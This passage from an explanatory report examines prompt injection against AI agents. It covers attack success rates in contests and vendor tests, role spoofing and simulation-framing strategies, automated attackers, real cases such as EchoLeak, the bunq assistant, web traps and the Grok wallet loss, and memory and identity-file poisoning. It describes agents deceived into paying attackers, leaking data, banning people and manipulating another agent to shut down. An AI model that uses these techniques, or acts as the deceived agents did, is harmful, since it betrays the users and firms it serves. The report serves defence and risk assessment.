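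Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users tend to read only the final reply. A log of the agent's tool calls would usually expose the attack, but these logs are long and hard to follow. In the contest, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the reply concealed it. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to succeed.

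This lowers the published rates, because an agent that took the harmful action and then mentioned it usually didn't count as a success for the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply passed in only 24% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

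For the invoice assistant, the 2% is arguably the more useful number, because a wrong payment leaves the account even if the assistant reports it straight away. Prompt reporting does give the head of accounts a better chance of recovering the money. Concealment matters more for attacks that build up over time, since an owner who notices the first diverted payment can stop the second.

### How many attackers lied about identity?

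Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Most attempts combined several strategies, four on average. The table shows the strategies that involved a false identity, grouped by the kind of deception.

| Deception | Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role spoofing | Imitating the model's own reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Role spoofing | Faking the boundaries between messages | 56,603 | 4.0% |
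| Role spoofing | Inventing user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Role spoofing | Faking a system message | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Impersonation | Posing as the user, an administrator or another authority | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| False persona | Presenting the task as a simulation, game or fiction | 9,263 | 3.7% |
| False persona | Telling the agent that it is something else | 13,783 | 3.3% |

Attackers posed as the user or some authority in about 41% of all attempts and faked a system message in 30%. These attempts succeeded only slightly more often than the overall average of 3.2%. Emotional manipulation succeeded less often, at 1.6%, although only 1,152 attempts used it.

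The table can't isolate the effect of a false identity, so it doesn't show that the effect is close to zero. A contestant who faked a system message may also have ordered the agent to keep quiet and claimed that the matter was urgent. The attempts also came from different people. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and some used one strategy over and over. Ye and colleagues' experiment changed the style of an attack but kept its argument, so it is much better evidence of what a disguise contributes.

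A few attacks were much more successful than average. In the most widely effective one, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the orders as coming from the simulation's controls. With small changes to the wording, this attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One contestant wrote all 63 successful versions. The attack resembles convincing the invoice assistant that it is a training simulator, but here the story came from retrieved content instead of the user.

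### One model, many rates

Several public tests cover Claude Opus 4.5, and comparing them shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. Besides the Arena results, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's scores on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, and Anthropic published results from its own tests of a browser agent.

| What the rate counts | Rate |
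|---|---|
| All attempts by Arena contestants | 0.5% |
| Attacks on a browser agent with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Replays of attacks that had beaten some model in the Arena | 2.5% |
| Strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Attacks on a browser agent without safeguards | 8.0% |
| Strong attacks, at least one success in 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Arena scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
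| Strong attacks, at least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |

Someone could accurately quote the model's attack success rate as 0.5% to praise it or 63% to criticise it. A rival model's rate is comparable only if it comes from the same row of the table.

Opus 4.5 is now several generations old. Newer models resist injections far better, and their results need the same care.

### With and without product safeguards

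In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results for the model alone and with some of the safeguards used in its products. For coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. For the browser, the safeguard was auto mode, which combines these probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with its reasoning step on.

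| Setting | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios beaten, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios beaten, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

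The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero in the last row, which attracted the most attention, holds only with auto mode on. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs probes but doesn't always run auto mode, so this test didn't measure the level of protection that some of its users have.

Zero successes also don't prove that the true rate is zero. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a test of 129 would still record no successes about one time in twenty. The test includes only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted.

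Safeguards greatly reduce the success of these attacks. Without them, attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With auto mode, attacks succeeded in one of 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and in none for Mythos 5. A firm that builds its own agent on one of these models without equivalent protection should expect results closer to the unprotected ones.

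Mythos 5 also shows why a model shouldn't be judged by a single test. When it came out, Anthropic reported that it had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. That result wasn't enough to predict how it would do in a browser, where only 0.93% of attempts succeeded against the smaller Sonnet 5 without safeguards.

Gray Swan has since built a new benchmark from later Arena rounds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report scores on it. It measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds in a given number of attempts. Anthropic reports 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen on Opus 5 without added safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.1% and 20.0% in the same comparison. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports fifteen-attempt scores of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

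GPT-5.6 Sol has two scores, 20.0% and 27.0%, on what looks like the same test. The companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic's had 1,130, while OpenAI's had 1,810 and drew on an additional round of the contest. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are therefore not directly comparable. If OpenAI's set was harder, as Sol's scores suggest, the real gap between the two models is probably smaller than 6.5 percentage points.

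Resistance doesn't always improve with each release. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test that Anthropic reported. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found those two models less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones, and adjusted when they refuse risky requests. Jailbreaks come from the user, so this doesn't show that the models became easier to attack through an email or web page. Still, a firm moving to GPT-6.2, or to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, shouldn't assume that earlier models' scores still apply.

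### What happens when an attacker keeps trying?

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until somebody tries 200 times. Suppose each attempt on the invoice assistant has a 0.5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.995. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

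1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.2% reduces this to 33%. With 1,000 attempts at 0.5%, the chance is more than 99%. Since sending an email costs almost nothing, a low success rate per attempt protects a firm only if something also limits the number of attempts.

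Repeated attack attempts are often far from independent. The strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of twenty and never in the other nineteen. The average success rate is still 0.5% per attempt, but even with 200 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed in only that one. Opus 5's computer-use results look like an extreme version of this. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of fourteen scenarios. If attempts were independent and the scenarios equally difficult, attackers would have succeeded in about nine. In coding, the same calculation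 predicts successful attacks in 27 of 40 scenarios, but attackers succeeded in only 13.

A firm can't tell from the average attack success rate whether its own assistant is in a scenario where it is harder to attack.

An attack that works on one target is also more likely to work on similar ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack that has beaten one firm's invoice assistant therefore has a far better than 0.5% chance of beating another firm's assistant that uses the same model in the same way. Anthropic notes that a single piece of text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. Across a thousand such agents, the average number compromised may be small, but they are likely to be compromised together.

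Attackers can also improve their odds by learning from failed attempts. In the Arena, total successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so contestants as a group did not steadily improve. But successes against a few models came faster for a while, probably because contestants had found an attack that worked and were reusing it.

Outside a test, each failed attempt may also expose the attacker. A firm that receives twenty strange invoices from one address can block that address, and Anthropic expects repeated attempts to raise the risk of detection. Safeguards that work against a single attempt may be less effective against repeated ones. VentureBeat reported that an attacker given 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

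### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to test a model is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. This takes few resources and lets researchers compare models on identical material, but it doesn't test what happens when an attacker studies a defence and adapts the attack to it. According to a summary by Dziemian and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

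A model with a perfect score on a fixed list of attacks may resist injections in general, or only the ones on the list. Such lists go out of date quickly. The attacks in Zou and colleagues' benchmark worked almost every time in 2025, but by mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it because Claude models had been at or near a perfect score for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason.

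Gray Swan's newer benchmark also uses a fixed list of attacks, even though its scores cover fifteen attempts. The contestants wrote those attacks against other models, and nobody revised them for Opus 5. The 2.0% is the chance that at least one of fifteen ready-made attacks works, which could be much lower than the chance that a person would succeed after an afternoon writing attacks against Opus 5.

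Some tests that developers call adaptive are only partly adaptive. Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with training, but Shade was trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. For the computer-use test, Shade was trained directly on the test scenarios. Anthropic also planned a public bug bounty in which outsiders would attack the finished model, but was still setting it up when it published the system card.

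OpenAI has put a great deal of computing power into building a stronger attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to find weaknesses in its browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which an attacking model, GPT-Red, trained together with a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still finished the user's task, so they couldn't earn it by refusing everything. As the defenders got better, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

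OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Arena, whose scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. This seriously weakens the case for treating the Arena's rates as an upper bound. The contestants had more information than most real attackers, but their average success rate is a poor guide to what the best attacker could do with the same information.

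GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, then used it on the real machine. It got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get many attempts at their target, but this limit offers less protection if they can practise on a copy first.

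OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models. One family of direct injections, which imitated the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that figure doesn't cover attacks placed in retrieved content such as invoices or web pages. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injections, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%.

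Astra had trained against this kind of attacker, so the result may partly reflect familiarity with it. The Gray Swan benchmark is a useful check because its attacks came from human contestants. A failure rate of 0.21% would add up to about 3% over fifteen independent attempts, but Astra scored 8.5% on the benchmark. The tests differ in other ways, and Gray Swan's selection of strong attacks may explain some of the gap. Still, the higher score is a reason not to treat 0.21% as a general measure of Astra's resistance.

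### Nearly 0% in one test, 100% in another

Opus 5 has one of the best records in all these tests, but in the role-spoofing experiments by Edelman and colleagues, forged user messages succeeded against it every time on short, routine tasks. The lack of product safeguards in those experiments can't fully explain the difference, because Opus 5 also had none on Gray Swan's benchmark, where a single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time.

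The tasks probably explain much of this. In the Arena, the harmful action was related to the agent's task but was always something the user clearly wouldn't want, such as adding a back door to their code. A model can refuse such an action without knowing who asked for it, but that doesn't help against the routine orders that Edelman and colleagues forged.

The attackers also differed. Arena contestants faked message boundaries in more than 56,000 attempts and succeeded in 4.0% of them, so faking boundaries isn't enough by itself. Edelman and colleagues forged both the content and the structure of a user's message. Contestants couldn't easily tailor an imitation to a particular model because the Arena hid the models' names. Most contestants also had to get the agent to hide what it had done, which the role-spoofing experiments did not require.

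Finally, the rates are averages over different kinds of attempts. The Arena counts every failed draft by every contestant as an attempt. The role-spoofing experiments applied one well-developed method to many pairs of tasks, so their rates apply to an attacker who has already refined a method.

Auto mode might stop some of these forgeries. Its probes check tool results for injected instructions, and a forged conversation may well look like one. Its classifier for outgoing actions would be less likely to catch them, because the invoice assistant is supposed to pay suppliers. For that assistant, the Arena's scenarios more closely resemble an invoice with instructions to delete the ledger than one with instructions to make an ordinary payment to the wrong account.

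## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows how many attacks people have tried on products in daily use or how many worked, whereas the organisers of a contest have both counts. The public record consists of separate cases, mostly published by security companies, and mixes three kinds of evidence.

Demonstrations of these attacks are plentiful and attempts are becoming easier to find, but confirmed losses are very rare. In a demonstration, researchers misdirect a real product under controlled conditions and usually tell its maker before they publish. This proves that the product had a flaw, but not that any criminal used it. An attempt is an attack aimed at real targets. It shows what criminals want agents to do, but not whether any agent did it. A confirmed loss requires evidence that money or data was lost because a deceived agent released it.

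### The October 2026 invoice campaign

On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud that targeted email agents as well as people. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the emails appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's firm and usually went to its financial controller. The invoice, for about $88,000, appeared to come from a real cybersecurity company. A fabricated chain of earlier replies made the bill seem already under discussion, and a 10% discount that was about to expire gave the controller a reason to pay quickly.

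Most of the techniques in the October emails are standard. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that also posed as chief executives and included a fabricated invoice and email thread. That campaign tried to get accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The October emails also contained an instruction, hidden from people, telling any agent that read the mailbox to forward the email and its invoice to an address that looked like the firm's own accounts-payable department.

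If an agent forwards a bill from the financial controller's mailbox to accounts payable, the controller appears to have already seen it. Yet forwarding an email sounds much less serious than paying a bill, and the agent may well have permission to do it without asking anyone.

The hidden instruction had no stated sender, and all the false identities were in the visible part of the email. But an agent that read the whole message would have seen both parts and could have thought the instruction came from the chief executive.

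Trent doesn't mention any agent that obeyed the instruction or any firm that paid, so the campaign counts as an attempt. Sublime also tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary of the email, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't say whether these models had a tool for forwarding email, which they would have needed to obey. The emails didn't target a particular product, so there was no single flaw to fix. Sublime caught them with a filter that checks incoming email for injected instructions.

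Barracuda, another email security company, had described a similar campaign two weeks earlier. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample email that looked like internal correspondence and carried a dangerous attachment for the human reader. If that person overlooked the email, its hidden instructions could make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. This can work even if the assistant has no permission to send or pay anything, because the person who trusts the summary takes the harmful action. Barracuda also described an invoice email that told the assistant to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. It did not say how widespread the campaign was.

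### Demonstrations in working products

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Copilot can read a user's email and a firm's files in Microsoft's storage and chat services. An attacker only had to send the user an email. When Copilot later read the mailbox to write an ordinary summary, the email's instructions could make it send internal files to the attacker, even if the user had never opened the message. The attacker had no authority over Copilot, but it treated the instructions as if they came from someone who did.

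Hive Security calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" prompt injection exploit demonstrated in a production AI system. Its severity score of 9.3 out of 10 measures how much harm an attack could do, not whether one took place. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customer had been affected.

In April 2026, a demonstration at the digital bank bunq showed that an assistant can do harm without sending any files out. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain how their company, Blue41, tested the assistant in the bank's app. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it retrieved the description and then presented a phishing message as a request from the bank to log in again.

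The instructions came from a stranger, but the customer saw a message from the bank's assistant in the bank's app. The assistant could mention real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email usually can't. The attack didn't require the assistant to have permission to move money. Sending the same text to a thousand customers would cost €20.

bunq already had filters against prompt injection. They missed this one because the text looked like ordinary transaction data when the filter examined it alone. Blue41 and bunq discussed several remedies, including showing the assistant less text written by outsiders and restricting the links it could give customers. They then checked together that bunq's changes had closed the gap. Vissers and Van hamme describe a controlled test and don't report an attack on any real customer.

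Another flaw let attackers deceive the software around the model. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read web pages and act on them. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could fake the user's click and start one of Claude's built-in tasks (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude could then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. Better source tracking by the model wouldn't have helped, because the software had already accepted the click as the user's.

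Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* describes a confused deputy in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams. The agent acted with a reviewer's permissions, so its behaviour didn't immediately look suspicious.

### Traps on the public web

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns on live websites, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as documentation for a piece of programming software and told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, to fix an error. The other posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents that it was the authoritative version.

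Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models in turn. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, paid for the worthless key. No model was fooled by the false DeBank site when it had the genuine one for comparison, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the false site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference. Ash had the same difficulty with the false Chris in the private channel.

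Criminals set the trap in this case, but the agents that paid were Zscaler's, in its own test environment. Mascellino reports no other victim, so the case is not a documented theft.

Google searched much more widely, using monthly archives of two to three billion web pages. Most of the suspicious text in its first results was harmless, and much of it came from articles about prompt injection. Gemini and then human reviewers checked the results, and the remaining cases included many pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and requests for agents to stay away. Some pages had instructions to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments or jokes by individual website owners.

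The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages that represents, so the absolute increase could be very small. The search left out email, the channel that matters most for the invoice assistant, as well as most social media and everything behind a login. It could also miss attacks with unusual wording.

### A confirmed loss

The clearest public case of a loss dates from May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X. Bankrbot is a trading agent that takes orders through posts on X, and its operator, Bankr, had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet for Grok's account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account controlled it entirely.

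An attacker got Grok to write a transfer order in a public reply. According to CryptoSlate's reconstruction, *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

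The order came from Grok's own account without anyone breaking into it, so a check of the account ID would have passed. Bankrbot wrongly treated whatever the account posted as a decision by the wallet's owner, when Grok was only replying to a stranger. The invoice assistant would have the same weakness if it took payment orders from a colleague's agent that also answers email from the public.

Bankr says about 80% of the money came back, and the rest is in dispute. Some details are uncertain because somebody deleted the attacker's original post before CryptoSlate could examine it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists the case.

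Other attacks on AI systems, including the 2025 espionage campaign and the abuse of Meta's tool for recovering Instagram accounts, have had real victims. But in those cases the attackers interacted with the system directly instead of planting instructions in content it retrieved.

### How complete is the record?

Security companies themselves described successful attacks as rare in the first half of 2026. In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), Darktrace counted only a handful of documented victims in May. In a post for Sublime, Bertiger and Wescott called prompt injection against agents that manage mailboxes "mostly proof of concept" and expected it to stay rare until more people used such agents.

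Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the prompt injections Sublime had observed in real email were of a different kind. These attacks use hidden text to try to make an AI security filter treat a malicious email as harmless. Wescott told IT Brew that there had been "a few dozen" unique cases in a single week, but that Sublime hadn't seen the method work. In an early example from September 2025, described in SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, an email posing as a Booking.com invoice contained instructions for any language model that scanned it to classify it as benign.

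A count of prompt injections that includes these emails is a poor measure of the danger to an agent with a payment tool. Companies also use the same terms differently. Sublime calls an emailed attack on an agent "direct" and an attack on a filter "indirect", but most researchers would call both indirect.

All these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to make the threat sound large. Their statements that attacks were rare are more believable because they went against that interest. The October reports need more care. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists an October 21 announcement about stopping email prompt injection and an October 26 report on the invoice campaign, which the company observed on October 22. The emails were real, but a company that has just improved its detector will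 find attacks it would previously have missed, so some of the apparent increase may come from better detection.

Vivid writing can also make a demonstration sound like a theft. Hive Security introduces EchoLeak with a scene in which a company's files are sent to an attacker's server within forty seconds, although it later calls EchoLeak a demonstrated exploit.

Under-reporting distorts the record in the other direction. Suppose an agent had forwarded the October invoice and the accounts department had paid it. Investigators would have found a forged email from the chief executive, which is enough to explain the loss without an agent. To discover the agent's part, they would have had to look for the hidden text and check the agent's log, where the forwarded email would have appeared as a permitted action. A private firm also has little reason to publicise such a mistake. Bankrbot's loss was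 much harder to overlook because the order and the transfer were public.

The small number of confirmed losses could therefore mean that attacks seldom succeed or that victims seldom recognise them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* suggests that criminals have not tried very hard so far, because deceiving people still works well enough that they have had little need to change their methods.

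That may be changing. Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums offering tools, starting at about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for agents. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates these findings to July and notes that Proofpoint had not established that the tools were widely used. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would follow the instructions in one sample file.

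However, criminals can deceive agents while continuing to deceive people. The October emails were meant to do both, and adding a hidden instruction to a fraudulent email takes almost no effort. Attempts could therefore become common even if very few succeed.

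## What happens when a false identity is written into the agent's memory?

Most of the emails and web pages in these cases could mislead an agent only while it was reading them. But a false statement that the agent saves to its own files can mislead it again whenever it loads them. For example, if the invoice assistant has noted that a stranger is deputy to the head of accounts, deleting the stranger's email doesn't remove the note.

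### Files that an agent keeps about itself

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations, so an agent has to keep its memory in files. OpenClaw's *agent workspace* documentation describes separate files for the agent's operating instructions and for its persona and tone. Other files hold a profile of the owner, long-term memories and daily logs.

The agent updates these files itself. When a conversation gets too long for the model's input, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important before compressing the text. Most of these updates are useful. For example, an owner who prefers short emails can say so once and not have to repeat it every morning.

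Other personal agents work similarly. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes a persona file, a memory file and a user profile that its Hermes Agent maintains for the user. All the agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) keep their identity in a core set of text files.

Memory usually doesn't record where a saved sentence came from, so the model receives the same words whether the owner dictated a line in the profile or the agent picked it up from an email. An ordinary request from the real owner can be enough to make the agent act on a false line. By default, OpenClaw even starts the agent every 30 minutes, without a message from anyone, to work through a checklist in another of its files.

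### The rulebook with holidays

Shapira and colleagues saw this happen to Ash, the agent that had deleted its own files for an impostor. In a separate test, a non-owner suggested to Ash that the two of them write a "constitution" of rules for managing the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, a site for sharing code and text, where the non-owner could keep editing it.

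The non-owner then added "holidays", days on which agents should behave in a particular way. One only changed how Ash talked to people. On another, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After the non-owner reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent the agent Flux a manipulative email to get it to do so. The non-owner also added a list of banned members with their alleged offences. Ash enforced the bans by removing people from the server, including some of the researchers. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

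The non-owner didn't have to pose as Ash's owner. Ash mistook text that the non-owner controlled for its own rules. Ash's files held a link to the document, not its text, so someone checking the files for changes would have found the link but missed any edits the non-owner made to the document.

### A test on a live agent

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such deceptions work, which Ash's case doesn't show. The tests used an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac Mini, with access to Gmail, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe. Stripe was in test mode, so no real money moved, and the researchers controlled every account that received an email.

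The researchers wrote 12 scenarios. Half involved leaking private data, such as a passport scan or customer records. The others involved actions that are hard to reverse, such as issuing refunds or permanently deleting emails. They tested four models on 88 cases each, 12 with no false entry and 76 with one, and averaged the results over five runs.

In most of the attacks, the attacker first got false material into the agent's files, and then a harmless-sounding request in a new session led the agent to use it. Wang and colleagues checked for real effects, such as an email arriving or a file disappearing. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

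The false material was of three kinds:

- **Identity files** cover the agent's persona, values and rules, and the profile of its owner. In one case, the attacker had a web address recorded as the owner's backup location. When the owner later asked for a backup, the agent uploaded login credentials to that address. It still recognised that the credentials were sensitive, but it treated the destination as authorised.
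- **Memory** covers facts and habits. In one case, a false note about the owner's habits made a batch of refunds look routine. Without the note, the agent asked before issuing them.
- **Skills** are add-on packages of written instructions, often with programs for the agent to run. The researchers installed skills that had harmful instructions or code hidden in them.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

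| Model | No false entry | Identity files | Skills | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 55.4% | 44.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 64.3% | 68.3% | 74.4% |

Tampering with the identity files more than doubled the average attack success rate. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate still more than tripled. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the first column is based on only 12 cases per model and varied considerably between runs. All four models now have successors.

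The skills results have less to do with identity than with whether the model reads the harmful text. When a skill's program contained the harmful code, three of the models ran it at least 98.6% of the time, generally without reading it first. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the code and refused, so it ran the code 77.1% of the time. When the harmful instructions were in the skill's written description, Opus 4.6 followed them only 3.3% of the time.

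These rates apply to an attacker who can already write to the agent as its user, so they don't measure a stranger's chance of doing the same from outside. Wang and colleagues explain on their project page that the agent treated the attacker's message as a normal user request. An impostor in a private channel, like the one who fooled Ash, might have the same access. Someone who can only email the agent would first have to get the model to follow instructions hidden in retrieved content, which today's best models usually resist.

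### Accepting the false entry and acting on it

An agent can stop this kind of attack by refusing to save the false entry or, if it saves the entry, by later refusing to act on it. Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of refusal separately by running extra tests in which the entry was already in the files.

| Model | Saved false identity entry | Acted on identity entry | Saved false memory | Acted on memory |
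|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 91.5% | 98.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The models were somewhat more careful with their identity files, especially the file of behavioural rules, than with their memory. Models that saved more false entries did not always act on more of them. GPT-5.4 saved more of the false identity entries than any other model but acted on fewer of them than Sonnet or Gemini did.

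The second chance is harder to take because the request now comes from the owner and the false entry is among the agent's own notes, so nothing looks wrong.

Agents also seem more likely to act on a false claim when it is written in their memory file. Half of the memory cases in the main test planted the claim earlier in the same conversation instead. Opus 4.6 acted on 40.0% of these, compared with 80.0% of the entries already in its memory file. Across the four models, the averages were 70.0% and 90.8%. The 74.4% for memory in the main results therefore combines lasting and temporary deceptions. The published figures imply that the main-test attacks that went through the memory file succeeded about 79% of the time.

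Wang and colleagues argue that false identity entries are harder to detect than false memories because an owner can check a supposed history of refunds against Stripe's records, while no record shows whom the owner trusts. That is true of private preferences, but an office could quickly check its staff list to see whether the head of accounts has a deputy.

### Reminding the agent to be careful

Wang and colleagues tested three defences that add text for the model to read, but only on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model.

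The first was a set of safety principles in the agent's rules file, such as taking extra care with anything irreversible. The second added relevant facts to its memory, such as that refunds are irreversible. The third was a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action. One check was whether it could trace the action to a clear and specific instruction from its owner. If the only basis was a stored note or an apparent habit, the agent had to ask.

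| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | No false entry | Identity files | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Safety principles | 13.3% | 49.2% | 55.0% | 75.4% |
| Safety facts | 8.3% | 36.2% | 35.8% | 76.9% |
| Checklist, installed only | 16.7% | 76.2% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Checklist, loaded every session | 1.7% | 9.2% | 17.5% | 63.8% |

With the principles in place, about half of the identity and memory attacks still worked. A general warning about irreversible actions doesn't contradict a note that a particular action is routine, so the model can accept both. The checklist did much better, probably because it tells the agent not to rely on stored notes alone. It did little to stop harmful code in skills, which runs without the model reading it.

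The checklist helped much less when the researchers installed it without loading it at the start of each session. Its description listed the sensitive operations it was for, but the agent didn't open it unprompted. The checklist is also a file in the agent's workspace, so it can be tampered with just as the agent's memory can.

The checklist's scores may also overstate how well it works. The study counted asking for confirmation as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would have scored perfectly against any attack that depended on the model's decision. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the checklist would have interrupted the owner's legitimate work.

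### Protecting the files

The researchers then tried to keep false entries out of the files. This time they also wrote a matching set of legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details, to measure how the defense affected them.

File protection cut the share of false entries that the agents saved from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut the share of legitimate updates they saved from 100% to about 6%. Sonnet 4.5 saved a slightly larger share of the false entries (16.8%) than of the legitimate ones (13.2%). Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between safety and what they call evolution, because attackers want to change the same files that let an agent learn.

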